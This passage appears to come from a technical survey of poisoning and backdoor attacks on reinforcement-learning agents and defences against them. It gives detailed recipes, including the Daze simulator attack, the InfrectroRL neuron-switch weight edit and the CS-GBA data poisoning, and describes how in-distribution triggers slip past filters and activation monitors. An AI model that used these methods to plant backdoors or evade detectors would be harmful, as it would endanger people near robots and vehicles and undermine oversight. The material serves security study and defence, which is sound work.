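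The size of a change to the rewards is a poor guide to its effect. In an example from Ma and colleagues, an agent in either of two states earns 1 for staying and 0 for moving to the other. Swapping the rewards for staying and moving changes all four rewards by 1 and makes moving the best action. Lowering all four by 1 is a change of the same size, but staying remains the best action.

An attacker's changes to the rewards can be small when the target policy is not much worse than the original. Ma and colleagues poisoned 400 records of a simulated vehicle, and its controller then stopped it near a point one unit from the intended one. The typical reward was 5.6, and the typical change to it was about 0.04. In a small maze, diverting the agent to a worse route took changes equal to about 12% of the rewards' Euclidean norm.

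An attacker can also change where actions lead. A poisoned simulator could send a car into the intersection whenever the robot chooses to go. The robot would learn to wait, even though every reward would be correct for what happened. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) analysed attacks on rewards and on transitions for agents that maximise their average reward per step. Their transition attack makes the actions the attacker doesn't want lead more often to the state with the worst prospects.

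Unlike reward attacks, transition attacks can be impossible. For example, if every state gives the same reward, changing the transitions cannot make one policy better than another. In a four-state example, Rakhsha and colleagues found no feasible transition attack once the required margin exceeded 0.85, while reward attacks still worked with larger changes to the rewards. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) later covered attackers who can manipulate both rewards and transitions.

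### Poisoning a learner that is still exploring

An attacker corrupting a fixed dataset sees every record and alters the data once. A learner that is still exploring keeps producing new records, and which ones it produces depends on the rewards it has already received, so a different attack takes the least effort.

A learner's regret is the reward it has lost compared with taking the best action from the start, and under good algorithms it grows more slowly than the number of steps. If the attacker in the one-state case lowers A's reward to 0.5 and leaves B's at 0.6, each try of A adds 0.1 to the regret under the poisoned rewards. If that regret is 10 after 1,000 steps, the learner has tried A 100 times, and the attacker has changed rewards by 100 × 0.5 = 50 in total. The split attack would have changed rewards by 0.25 at every step, or 250 in total, and that total would keep growing at the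 same rate. The split attack therefore requires more change here, although it looked like the smaller attack on fixed data.

Rakhsha and colleagues proved this in general. If the attacker alters feedback only for unwanted actions, an efficient learner, whose regret grows slowly, takes those actions less and less often, so the average amount of tampering per step falls towards zero.

Non-adaptive attacks make the same change whenever the same situation comes up. Zhang and colleagues studied an adaptive attacker who also reads the learner's current Q-table and calculates what the next update will do. If the update would leave the actions in the order the attacker wants, the attacker can leave the reward unchanged, so an adaptive attack can need fewer changes.

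For example, suppose the learner values A at 0.9 and B at 0.6, ignores future rewards, and computes each new value from 10% of the old value and 90% of the new reward. The learner tries A, and the attacker replaces the reward of 1.0 with 0.46. The new value of A is 0.09 + 0.41 = 0.50, so the learner values B more than A after one change. If the learner took only 10% from each new reward, the attacker would need a reward of −3.1 for the same effect, so the method depends on a high limit on how much the attacker can change the reward at each step.

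Adaptive attacks also save time on exploration. An attacker with fixed rewards has to wait for the learner to visit all the states through random moves, which in the worst case takes time exponential in the number of states. An adaptive attacker uses temporary rewards to lead the learner to one target state, sets its behaviour there and moves on to the next. If there are few target states, the time grows only polynomially with the total number of states.

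In a chain of five states, the learner deviated from the attacker's target policy for an average of 9,430 out of 100,000 steps under a fixed attack and 30 under an adaptive one. The adaptive attack had an advantage because it could change each reward by up to 1, compared with 0.2 for the fixed attack. The step counts also don't show how many rewards each attack altered. When Zhang and colleagues limited both kinds of attack to 0.1, the adaptive ones did no better. With the limit at 1, they also trained a deep reinforcement-learning agent to improve on the handmade adaptive attack, which reduced the count to 13. The victim in all these runs learned with a simple Q-table.

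An attacker may not be able to read the learner's Q-table. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) describes attacks on deep learners that require no knowledge of the learning algorithm or the environment's dynamics. Corrupting the rewards in a small fraction of training steps caused agents trained with DQN, PPO and SAC to learn low-performing policies in classic control tasks and tasks with simulated bodies. The attacker's goal was only to make the agents perform badly, which allows far more freedom than making them learn a specific policy.

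### When poisoning fails

Sometimes a learner needs no special defence. If the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, no Q-value can shift by more than Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run. Two actions can shift in opposite directions, so their order is safe as long as

Δ < (1 − γ) · (gap between their Q-values) / 2.

At the intersection, the smallest gap was 11 points, on the clear road. With γ = 0.9, an attacker who can change each reward by less than 0.55 cannot alter the final policy. Zhang and colleagues prove this for Q-tables with a falling learning rate and endless exploration. They also show that an attack is always feasible above a second threshold, which is 10.45 for making the robot wait on the clear road. In their chain example, attacks also succeeded below the second threshold.

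Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should give the best action a large lead over the others. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the lead, but this helps only if the attacker's limit doesn't grow with the rewards.

Whether an attack is feasible also depends on how the learner generalises. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. It gives a test, again a convex program, for whether an attacker can impose a given policy with total corruption that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

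The one-state case shows why the answer can be no. Suppose action A's reward is 1.0 × w and action B's is 0.6 × w, where the true value of the shared weight w is 1. To make the learner choose B without corrupting rewards forever, the attacker must leave B's reward at 0.6. But each time the learner receives 0.6 for B, it can infer that w = 1 and that A's reward is therefore 1.0, so it keeps returning to A. If each action had its own weight, the attacker could just lower A's reward.

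Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to deep reinforcement-learning environments by learning a linear approximation of each. Poisoning was much harder where the test predicted robustness. They caution that the guarantee holds for the approximation but may not for the original environment.

### Defences and their assumptions

Robust estimation replaces the average with a statistic that a few extreme records cannot move. If the reward for A was 1.0 in each of 100 records and an attacker lowers one of them by 50, the mean falls to 0.5 but the median stays at 1.0. This defense assumes that most of the records for each state and action are clean. An attacker who lowers every record by 0.5 shifts the median as far as the mean. In the maze that Ma and colleagues poisoned, the data held only one record for each state and action, so the learner had no others to compare it with.

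Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, instead exploit the attacker's thrift. An attacker who makes the smallest sufficient change leaves the target policy ahead by exactly the required margin, and this limits what the true rewards can have been. In the one-state case, the defender sees A paying 0.75 and B paying 0.85, a lead of exactly 0.1. The true rewards could then be 0.75 + x and 0.85 − x for any x from 0 upwards. A policy that picks A with probability p earns

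0.75p + 0.85(1 − p) + x(2p − 1).

If p is below one half, a large x makes this arbitrarily bad. Setting p = 0.5 gives the best worst case, a guaranteed reward of 0.80. The true rewards were 1.0 and 0.6, so the defended agent earns 0.80, while an undefended one would always choose B and earn 0.60. If nobody had attacked, the defended agent would have earned 0.05 less than the undefended one.

For larger problems, Banihashem and colleagues find the defended agent's policy by solving a linear program, and they prove that its true score is at least its score under the poisoned rewards. In a four-state chain, the defended agent scored 0.03, compared with 0.34 for the best policy and apparently −0.42 for the attacker's, though the caption seems to swap two of the numbers.

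The guarantee holds only if the attacker makes the change with the smallest Euclidean size, the margin stays within an upper limit, and the transition probabilities are correct. An adaptive attacker can exceed the margin limit with a somewhat larger change. If the defender expects a margin of at most 0.2, the attacker can put B ahead by 0.3, which increases the size of the change from 0.35 to 0.50. The defender then sees no sign of an attack and always chooses B.

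Other defences limit the damage without reconstructing the true rewards. Banihashem and colleagues mention learners built for an adversary who can corrupt a limited number of episodes in any way they like. In its simplest form, a guarantee of this type is

regret ≤ B(T) + c · C,

where regret now refers to the true rewards, B(T) is the bound without an attack after T steps, C is the total corruption and c depends on the problem. An ordinary learner has no such protection. In the earlier example, the attacker spent 50 and the learner chose B 900 times, losing 0.4 each time, or 360 in all. The longer training continues, the worse this ratio becomes. The bound is useful only if C is small compared with the length of training. An attacker who can afford to corrupt a fixed share of all steps makes C grow as fast as T, and the learner may then never recover.

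### Faults in the hardware

The safety threshold above assumes that no single change exceeds Δ. A processor fault can break that assumption by writing infinity into the learner's memory. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) caused such faults in a microcontroller through voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs the power supply.

Slooff and colleagues mainly tested a traffic-light controller for one simulated intersection. It had 256 states and two signal phases, so its Q-table had 512 cells, and it kept learning while in use. They glitched its updates until one cell held +∞, then stopped glitching. Accumulated waiting time rose 148-fold, from about 133 to 19,500 seconds, and the average queue grew from about 7 vehicles to 35. The controller did not recover during the 100 episodes of the test, although about 20 cells, under 4% of the table, were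 corrupted. These figures are averages over three runs.

Infinite errors persist because of this controller's update rule, which keeps 90% of a cell's old value at each update. A finite error shrinks to about a third of its size after ten updates, but an infinite value stays infinite. The rule also adds the highest value available in the next state, so the value of any action that leads to a state with an infinite cell soon becomes infinite too. Slooff and colleagues saw the same contrast when they inserted faulty values into an agent with 16 features in a small grid game. The agent recovered from all 23 finite errors that had changed its policy, but from only 2 of 30 infinite or undefined values. Agents whose features were shared between states recovered less reliably from finite errors.

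Neural networks are also vulnerable. Slooff and colleagues used at most five pulses to glitch a single training step of a small deep Q-network. In the most damaging trials, all 340 of its weights became undefined. Robust Q-learning, an algorithm designed for uncertain transitions, did not prevent such faults.

Glitching the traffic controller's learning step was a better attack than glitching its decisions. When Slooff and colleagues glitched its decisions, they found no setting that reliably forced a wrong signal phase, and in one sweep at least 99% of attempts crashed the device, which an operator would notice. A controller corrupted during learning kept running.

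Slooff and colleagues tested a defence called triple redundancy, which keeps three copies of the Q-table and takes a majority vote after each update. Of 200 glitched updates, 72 corrupted the table, and the vote corrected all 72. The other 128 halted the device, so an attacker could still put the traffic lights out of action. They did not glitch the voting step in this test. When they did so in the grid game, some glitches needlessly reset a cell to 0 in all three copies, so the agent had to relearn it, and others changed the action the agent chose. They did not test an attacker who corrupts several copies in the same update. Redundancy also does not protect against poisoned rewards, because all three copies learn from the same reward. They suggest, but did not test, the simpler safeguard of rejecting infinite and undefined values before they reach the table.

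The attack requires physical access, and in these experiments the device's own software signalled when to glitch. A real attacker would have to find the right moment from outside, probably after practising on an identical device. However, roadside cabinets and delivery robots spend much of their time unattended, and the attacker needs access only until the faulty value is in the table.

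## Planting backdoors in reinforcement-learning policies

Ordinary testing may expose an agent that learned from corrupted rewards, but a backdoored agent can pass the same tests until its trigger appears. A robot might cross an intersection safely for months, then drive into another vehicle when someone hangs a piece of foam in front of its camera. Researchers have done this with small robots in the laboratory. They have also hidden backdoors in simulators, training libraries, recorded data and trained networks.

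### Two aims and a budget

The attacker chooses a trigger δ and a target action a⁺, such as "accelerate". The first aim is for the policy to choose a⁺ with probability π(a⁺ | δ(s)) close to 1 in every state s, where δ(s) is the observation with the trigger added. The attack success rate is the average of this probability. Motor commands vary continuously and rarely match a target exactly, so *Beware Untrusted Simulators* counts an action as a success if every component is within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1.

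The attacker's second aim is for the agent to perform normally when the trigger is absent. Researchers measure this by comparing the poisoned agent's return with that of an agent trained without interference. The attack's success rate is not enough on its own, because a robot that always accelerates would score 100% but would not be deployed.

The poisoning rate β is the share of training steps at which the attacker inserts the trigger. At a rate of 1%, a run of two million steps contains 20,000 triggered observations. Attackers prefer a low rate because it is harder to notice and interferes less with the agent's ordinary learning.

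### Attacks that change rewards

TrojDRL, a 2019 attack by Kiourti and colleagues, works while the agent interacts with its environment. The attacker adds the trigger to some observations and raises the reward if the agent responds with the target action. Some versions also replace the agent's action. But a fixed bonus may be too small. In the earlier intersection example, going in front of a car scored 189 points less than waiting, so a bonus of 5 would not make "go" the better choice.

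BadRL poisons samples more sparingly. According to *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), it ranks training states by their influence on the policy and poisons only the most critical ones.

*PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes BackdooRL as an attack on competitive games in which the trigger is a series of moves by the opponent. Once the victim is in use, the attacker only has to control another player, as in the attack with the adversarial goalkeeper that never stood up. That attack depended on finding an existing weakness, whereas BackdooRL creates one, which requires full control of the victim's training.

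SleeperNets and Q-Incept let the agent complete a stretch of experience, then edit the record before the agent learns from it. The attacker can therefore base the edits on how each action turned out. Q-Incept, for example, uses the recorded rewards to work out which actions led to high or low returns. These attacks often require malware that can read and write the training machine's memory.

### Daze, an attack without access to rewards

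Many robot simulators do not handle rewards. MuJoCo and PyBullet, two common ones, receive an action and return the next state, and the user's code computes the reward. A malicious developer of such a simulator could not use TrojDRL or its successors, because they all rely on rewards. Daze, the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, interferes with the agent's actions instead. It exploits the fact that acting at random works badly in almost any useful task.

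1. Most of the time, the simulator works correctly. At a share β of steps, it adds the trigger to the observation it returns.
2. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator does not carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again.
3. If the agent responds with anything else, it enters a "dazed" period in which the simulator ignores its choices and carries out random actions. The simulator marks the observations in this period with a fixed change, such as added noise, to keep them distinct from normal ones.

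Because of the second step, an agent can learn an action that would wreck it. When a robot in training responds to the trigger with "accelerate", the simulator discards the command, so it causes no collision, but on a real road the motors would carry it out.

Suppose a normal step earns a reward of 1 and a random step earns 0.2. An agent that disobeys takes one random step out of the triggered state and is then dazed. Each further random step leaves it dazed with probability 0.8, so the daze lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 steps on average. Disobeying therefore leads to six random steps on average and loses 6 × (1 − 0.2) = 4.8 in undiscounted reward, while obeying loses nothing. The agent has the same incentive as if the attacker had added 4.8 to its reward for obeying, yet every reward is correct for what happened in the simulator.

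The paper proves that if random behaviour is never optimal in the original task, an optimal policy in the altered simulator always takes the target action when it observes the trigger. This policy is also optimal in the original task, because an agent that always obeys never experiences the random actions. The assumption can fail in some states, such as where two routes are equally long, but the attack should still work as long as random actions are likely to do harm later. The proof does not show that a real training run will find an optimal policy, so the case for Daze also depends on experiments.

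In the version tested, the number of random steps depends on how far the agent's action is from the target. With the usual setting, k = 8, any wrong choice from a list of actions causes eight random steps. A wrong motor command causes up to 16, with fewer the closer it is to the target, which helps the agent find the target action. In the one-legged Hopper task, k = 1 gave success rates of 25–40%, while k = 8 gave 86–94%. Raising the poisoning rate from 0.25% to 2% did not consistently improve results.

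The table shows results in simulation for PPO agents with a poisoning rate of 1%, averaged over five training runs. In Intersection, a wheeled robot crosses after another robot has passed. In Waiter, a robot carries a ball on a plate.

| Task | Success: Daze | Success: TrojDRL | Success: SleeperNets | Return without poisoning | Return after Daze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 92% | 20% | 3% | 1,736 | 1,628 |
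| Hopper | 94% | 26% | 8% | 2,085 | 2,322 |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | 99% | 66% | 0% | −5.4 | −5.1 |
| Intersection | 92% | 66% | 100% | 238 | 227 |
| Waiter | 93% | 5% | 75% | 441 | 393 |

Daze's lead over the other attacks is less impressive than it appears, because TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for agents that choose from a list of actions, and Daze's developers adapted them to motor commands. On four Atari games, which required no adaptation, SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time and Daze 98–100%. Daze also disturbs more of the training than its poisoning rate reflects, since the random steps made up another 0.2–2.3% of steps in the table's tasks. The more important result is that Daze works without access to rewards.

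In HalfCheetah, Hopper and Reacher, the trigger was a number appended to the sensor readings, which a user would probably notice. Intersection and Waiter were more realistic because the trigger was an object in the camera image.

### Demonstrations on real robots

In physical tests of Daze, the Intersection policy was transferred from simulation to a TurtleBot2, a small wheeled robot with a depth camera. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. Without it, the robot waited for a second TurtleBot to pass and then crossed. In one video with the trigger, the robot begins to stop, then continues forward and hits the other robot. In a test of the Waiter policy, a larger Fetch robot spun to the left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball.

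The 92% success rate for Intersection comes from simulation. The evidence from the physical robots consists of videos and speed measurements from two runs per task, which show that a backdoor can still work after the move to hardware, but not how reliably. The laboratory was also nearly identical to the simulator, with flat walls to hide background objects. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes the demonstration as the first known of its kind, but the paper by Huang and colleagues, which also reports a backdoor on a real robot, first appeared a month earlier, so it is unclear which demonstration came first.

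Huang and colleagues used a TurtleBot3 that navigates with a colour camera and LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. A printed patch on the floor can change the camera image, but the attacker does not control the LiDAR readings, which change as the robot moves. Their attack, DGBA, therefore trains the policy on many versions of the patch instead of one. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, produces the patches, and the training program varies their size and brightness and partly covers some of them.

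DGBA inserts patches only at the 5% of training steps with the largest absolute advantage. The advantage measures how much better or worse an action turned out than the critic expected, and PPO learns most from steps where it is large in either direction. The attacker chooses whether the robot should turn left, turn right, drive straight ahead or stop when the patch is in view. The table gives results on the physical robot for PPO and TRPO, an older, related algorithm. Each cell shows how often the robot reached its goal without the patch, followed by how often it carried out the attacker's behaviour with the patch.

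| Attack | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% / – | 93% / – |
| TrojDRL | 86% / 35% | 83% / 44% |
| BadRL | 87% / 57% | 88% / 47% |
| SleeperNets | 89% / 21% | 88% / 12% |
| DGBA | 89% / 84% | 91% / 76% |

These figures are stronger evidence than a few videos, though Huang and colleagues don't state how many trials they are based on. DGBA's success rate on PPO fell from 84% to 43% with a single fixed patch instead of varied ones, and from 84% to 52% with randomly chosen training steps. Huang and colleagues attribute the benefit of varied patches to the changing LiDAR readings, but the patch generator uses only the camera image, and they did not compare robots with and without LiDAR. Varied patches may instead prepare the policy for differences in lighting and viewing angle.

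DGBA's threat model allows the attacker to alter a small part of the training data but not the reward. However, its training procedure follows each normal update with a second one that directly pushes the policy towards the target behaviour, which an attacker who can only edit data could not do. Its results are therefore better evidence of what a dishonest supplier who trains the policy could achieve than of what data poisoning could. The extra update may also account for some of DGBA's lead over the other attacks.

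### Backdoors in training code and finished weights

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks on teams that reuse other people's work. One, TrojanentRL, alters the rollout buffer, the part of a training library that stores recent experience. When the altered buffer detects white pixels in the corner of the image, it changes observations and rewards. Every policy trained with the library acquires the backdoor, even if the team changes the network or retrains from scratch. Replacing the library and then retraining should remove it.

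InfrectroRL alters the weights of a finished policy and requires no training data. It turns one neuron in each layer into part of a switch:

1. The attacker picks a neuron in the first layer and sets its weights to zero for all pixels outside the trigger area.
2. For each trigger pixel, the attacker chooses the brightest value if the neuron's weight is positive and the darkest if it is negative. This pattern gives the neuron its largest possible input.
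3. The attacker then adjusts the neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, so that the total is just above zero for the exact pattern and below zero for almost anything else. The neuron outputs zero whenever the total is negative.
4. One neuron in each later layer amplifies the signal, and the last one raises the target action and suppresses the others.

For example, suppose the trigger has three pixels and the neuron's weights for them are 10, −10 and 10. The pattern that gives the largest weighted sum is white, black, white, or (1, 0, 1), with a sum of 20. With a bias of −19.5, the neuron outputs 0.5. If one pixel differs by 0.05, the output is zero. If two later neurons in sequence each multiply the signal by 10, the 0.5 grows to 50, enough to outweigh typical differences between actions.

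Without the trigger, the policy behaves as if someone had deleted the neurons on this path. Deleting them usually costs a large network little performance, and Vyas and colleagues derive a bound on the performance loss that grows with the weights of the deleted path.

The next table gives their results on six Atari games. Each cell shows the success rate, followed by the share of normal performance that the agent kept without the trigger.

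| Game | TrojDRL | BadRL | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 99% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| Breakout | 27% / 95% | 90% / 95% | 30% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| Qbert | 33% / 78% | 50% / 76% | 31% / 90% | 100% / 85% |
| Space Invaders | 27% / 95% | 100% / 79% | 23% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| Seaquest | 99% / 76% | 100% / 92% | 97% / 76% | 100% / 87% |
| Beam Rider | 100% / 90% | 100% / 95% | 100% / 91% | 100% / 94% |

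InfrectroRL almost always produces the target action, and it takes minutes of computation. Two published defences, discussed in the next section, failed to remove it. TrojanentRL often disrupts the agent without controlling it. In Breakout, it produced the target action only 30% of the time, compared with 25% for an agent choosing at random among the game's four actions. The trigger still reduced the agent's score by 41% in Breakout and by over 70% in Qbert and Space Invaders.

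Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. TrojDRL reached 27% in Breakout here and 98.5% in the tests for *Beware Untrusted Simulators*.

### Backdoors in recorded data

An agent that learns offline from a fixed log should be harder to backdoor. Algorithms such as conservative Q-learning (CQL) lower the estimated value of actions that are unlike those in the log, and this may cancel the high reward that an attacker attaches to a strange action. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, found a way around this obstacle. They first train their own Q-network on the clean log and use it to choose which 5% of the records to alter. They pick those with the largest value of

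|r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|,

which is the error that Q-learning tries to remove. These records have the strongest influence on what the agent learns.

In each of them, the attacker sets one sensor reading to its 95th percentile in the log, a high but valid value, and leaves related readings unchanged. For example, the knee reading might indicate a strong bend while the hip reading indicates a straight leg. Each reading would pass a range check on its own, but the combination is rare enough to serve as a trigger. The attacker then moves the recorded action a few small steps towards lower value and assigns it a high reward. The altered action stays close to the original, so CQL does not treat it as unusual.

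Zhao and colleagues measured the loss in return instead of a success rate. On the two-legged Walker2d, a poisoned CQL agent scored 3,430 without the trigger and 452 when it appeared at every tenth step. With the trigger at every twentieth step, the agent still scored 3,166. A single run of five triggered steps per episode reduced the score to 1,973. The walker can evidently recover from one bad step if it has enough time before the next. An attacker with only occasional access to the sensors would therefore do better with a short burst. The choice of which records to alter also mattered. When a random 5% were altered, the agent still scored 2,972 with the trigger at every tenth step.

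### Backdoors in agents trained to respect safety limits

In PNAct, the attacker trains a single agent under a safety-cost limit, like the robot teams described earlier, and supplies it to the victim. First, the attacker obtains a safe policy and an unsafe one that ignores the cost. The backdoored policy then learns to copy the safe policy in normal situations and the unsafe one when the trigger is present. It also learns to avoid the action that the other policy would take. If a⁺ is the action to copy and a⁻ the action to avoid, training minimises

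λ · (distance from a⁺) − (1 − λ) · (distance from a⁻),

where λ sets the balance between the two.

Guo and colleagues tested PNAct on simulated robots that have to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The trigger is five vases at fixed positions, so the attacker can activate the backdoor by moving objects. In one version of the task, with a cost limit of 25, the trigger raised the average cost from 23 to 46 and the average reward from 16 to 22. An agent without a backdoor had a cost of about 26 with the same arrangement, so the vases alone do not explain the result.

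The attack met its developers' criteria in 40 of 45 combinations of robot, training algorithm and trigger frequency. Most failures occurred when triggered episodes were rarest in training. However, the criteria use averages, and costs varied widely between episodes. In the example above, some episodes must have exceeded the limit even without the trigger, so the policy was not reliably safe in normal use either.

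### Which attackers could get this access?

Backdoors are a plausible threat to any team that downloads a trained policy. The supplier can train a backdoor into the policy, as in PNAct, or someone else can use InfrectroRL to alter a clean policy and upload it again under a similar name. Neither attack requires breaking into the team's computers. Nobody can review weights line by line as they would source code, so the team depends on tests and on knowing where the file came from, which a later section covers.

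To attack a policy through its training code, an attacker must get a malicious change into a library that the team uses. Vyas and colleagues cite cases from ordinary software, including a fake package called torchtriton that affected users of the machine-learning library PyTorch. None of their examples involved a backdoor in a learned agent, but they show that developers install compromised code. TrojanentRL is a plausible use of such access because it affects every policy trained with the library. A reviewer could find it by reading the buffer's code, or by recomputing some rewards and comparing them with the stored ones.

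Comparing rewards would not reveal Daze, and a malicious simulator could hide its trigger and random steps among the random variations that robot developers add on purpose. Daze's developers recommend simulators whose code the team can inspect. Teams that use a widely read open-source simulator probably face less risk than those that rent a closed one in the cloud. Daze works under a restriction that does not apply to many downloadable training environments. These include the task and compute the reward themselves, so their developers could use TrojDRL.

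SleeperNets and Q-Incept often require an attacker who can rewrite the training machine's memory. Such an attacker could probably skip these elaborate methods and alter the finished weights instead, so the results mainly show how well a backdoor can work with almost unlimited access. CS-GBA needs less access, but its attacker must still rank a whole dataset and edit the most influential records. That is realistic for whoever publishes or hosts the data, but not for someone who contributes a few recordings.

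The attacker also has to present the trigger after the policy is in use. An attacker can place a foam shape, floor patch or vase just by visiting the right location, but generally needs access to the robot's data to insert a false joint reading or a pattern in the corner of a video frame. The developer of a poisoned simulator may not know who trained a robot with it or where that robot is used. A backdoor planted through a simulator is therefore more useful against a chosen company than against everyone who downloads the simulator.

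## Detecting and removing backdoors

A team can test a downloaded policy for weeks without finding its backdoor. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoored policy as one that matches the best policy in every state that normal use leads to, but may do anything elsewhere, so ordinary tests cover only states where the two policies agree. In *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), Chen, Chin and colleagues tested backdoored agents in a race between two simulated humanoids. Normal play didn't set off the backdoor in any of 500 trials of up to 1,000 episodes each, and opponents that moved at random set it off in only 3% of trials.

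Even a tester who comes across the trigger may miss the harm, because the triggered action can earn a higher immediate reward than the right one. In an example from Bharti and colleagues, the triggered action earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while the right action earns nothing at first and 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the triggered action is worth 1 in total and the right one 99.

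Certificates based on added noise don't cover backdoors, because a trigger can change the observation by more than the certified budget. Researchers have tried four other approaches, which differ in what they require from the defender. A "clean" environment is one where the attacker cannot show the trigger.

| Approach | Access to the policy | What else the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
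| Filter observations | Run it | A clean environment | A filter in front of the policy |
| Monitor activations | Read its internal signals | A clean environment | An alarm |
| Explain failures, then retrain | Change its weights | Recorded failures caused by the trigger | A new policy |
| Search for triggers | Run it | A simulator for trying out many continuations | A list of triggers, and safer actions when they appear |

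### Filtering observations

Bharti and colleagues run the policy in a clean environment, record its observations and calculate the directions in which they vary most. During deployment, a filter projects each new observation onto these directions before the policy receives it. Suppose a robot has two distance sensors that face the same way, so their clean readings are always equal. If the true distance is 1.0 and a trigger changes the readings to (1.4, 0.6), the filter removes the trigger by returning (1.0, 1.0).

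If the trigger lies entirely in the directions that the filter removes, and rewards are between 0 and 1, the loss in return is at most

L / (1 − γ)² · √(sum of the variances in the removed directions) + ε.

L measures how quickly the action probabilities change with the observation, and ε is the error from having a limited number of clean observations. The first term is the loss caused by the filter itself, which also discards some genuine detail. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the bound is informative only if the square root is below 0.01, since the return cannot exceed 100.

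Bharti and colleagues tested the filter on two Atari games, with a trigger in an unused byte of memory in Boxing and a white square in the corner of the screen in Breakout. Two other groups got very different results with the filter in Breakout. Chen and colleagues report that it raised a backdoored agent's score from 16.3 to 21.5 when the trigger kept appearing, close to the agent's score of 22.9 without the trigger. In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured a score of 2.5 with the filter and 16.4 without it. Both groups used a 3 × 3 trigger, so the difference probably comes from settings such as how many directions the filter keeps.

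The filter is also slow for images, because 28,224 inputs can take hundreds of millions of multiplications per step. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) found in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* that the method ran for several days, longer than training the agent had taken. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same idea to programs that control mobile networks and reports full recovery with as few as eight clean observations, but it also assumes that the trigger lies in the removed directions.

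### Triggers that look normal

An attacker can avoid those directions. Gaps in the wall of bricks occur in every game of Breakout, unlike a white square in the corner. Vyas and colleagues used a missing brick as the trigger, in a pattern that looks plausible but that play could not practically produce. They call this an in-distribution trigger, an idea they trace to a 2021 paper by Ashcraft and Karra. Such a trigger fits the range of observations that the defender expects and almost never arises by chance, but an attacker can set it up on purpose.

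The filter removed the white square trigger but not the missing brick trigger. Bricks disappear in every game, so their pixels vary a lot in clean play, and the filter has to preserve them so the agent can tell which bricks are left. The trigger is unusual only as a combination of ordinary features, and a defender cannot treat every rare combination as an attack because a complex environment constantly produces harmless ones. The attacker mainly has to choose a combination rare enough for ordinary testing to miss.

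One way to detect backdoors is to train a detector on many example agents. Vyas and colleagues describe TrojAI, a challenge run by the US agencies IARPA and NIST, which used 300 agents and in-distribution triggers. Acharya and colleagues had some success in that challenge with a detector based on how strongly each input affects the agent's value estimates. But few buyers of a policy could train or obtain hundreds of labelled agents for their own task.

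### Monitoring activations

Vyas and colleagues instead look for the trigger's effect inside the network. They trained a backdoored PPO agent to cross a small grid with a wall of lava. The trigger is three extra lava squares that form a cross with the wall. When they appear, the agent walks into the lava. Without the trigger, it succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes, as did an agent with no backdoor.

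The monitor records the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and notes the 2nd and 98th percentiles for each. In use, it counts the activations outside these limits and raises an alarm if there are too many. The best version detected 92% of episodes with the trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of episodes without it. The monitor needs very little computation, and a car could respond to an alarm by handing control to a person.

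These figures are probably optimistic. Vyas and colleagues tried nine sets of limits, each with 80 alarm thresholds, and reported the best combination, which a defender who has never encountered the trigger could not identify. False alarms would also outnumber real ones in practice. If one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger, the monitor raises about 30 false alarms for each real one.

They also don't report how the agent without a backdoor reacts to the lava cross. If its activations are just as unusual, the monitor detects odd scenery, which could still be useful but would not show that a policy has a backdoor. The monitor also evaluates whole episodes, so its alarm may come after the agent has walked into the lava. *PolicyGuard* (2026) aims to provide a defence that works at each step, and *BehaviorGuard* (2026) also proposes one for agents in operation.

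### Explaining failures, then retraining

Yuan and colleagues doubt that defenders can usually get a clean environment, since a realistic simulator of road traffic is beyond most users of a policy. Bharti and colleagues suggest a few days of driving in an enclosed facility, which keeps attackers out but also leaves out many situations that a car will meet. SHINE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, works in the environment where the attack takes place:

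1. The defender records episodes, including some in which the trigger made the agent fail.
2. A model learns to predict each episode's outcome and shows which steps contributed most to the failures.
3. For those steps, a second calculation hides as much of the observation as possible without changing the agent's action. If nine pixels in a corner are enough to make the agent move left, they are probably the trigger.
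4. The agent retrains with PPO in the same environment. A penalty discourages changes to its behaviour in states that don't contain the recovered trigger.

The table shows scores for the three Atari games and win rates for the others. Pong is scored per point, from −1 to 1. The Atari agents were backdoored with TrojDRL, the StarCraft teams with a similar attack, and the agents in the last three games with BackdooRL, which uses an opponent's movements as the trigger.

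| Task | With trigger: before → after SHINE | Without trigger: before → after SHINE |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.01 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| Breakout | 16.4 → 28.6 | 22.3 → 25.4 |
| Space Invaders | 108 → 833 | 685 → 835 |
| StarCraft (QMIX algorithm) | 20% → 99% | 100% → 99% |
| StarCraft (COMA algorithm) | 62% → 92% | 96% → 97% |
| Runner against blocker | 18% → 48% | 50% → 50% |
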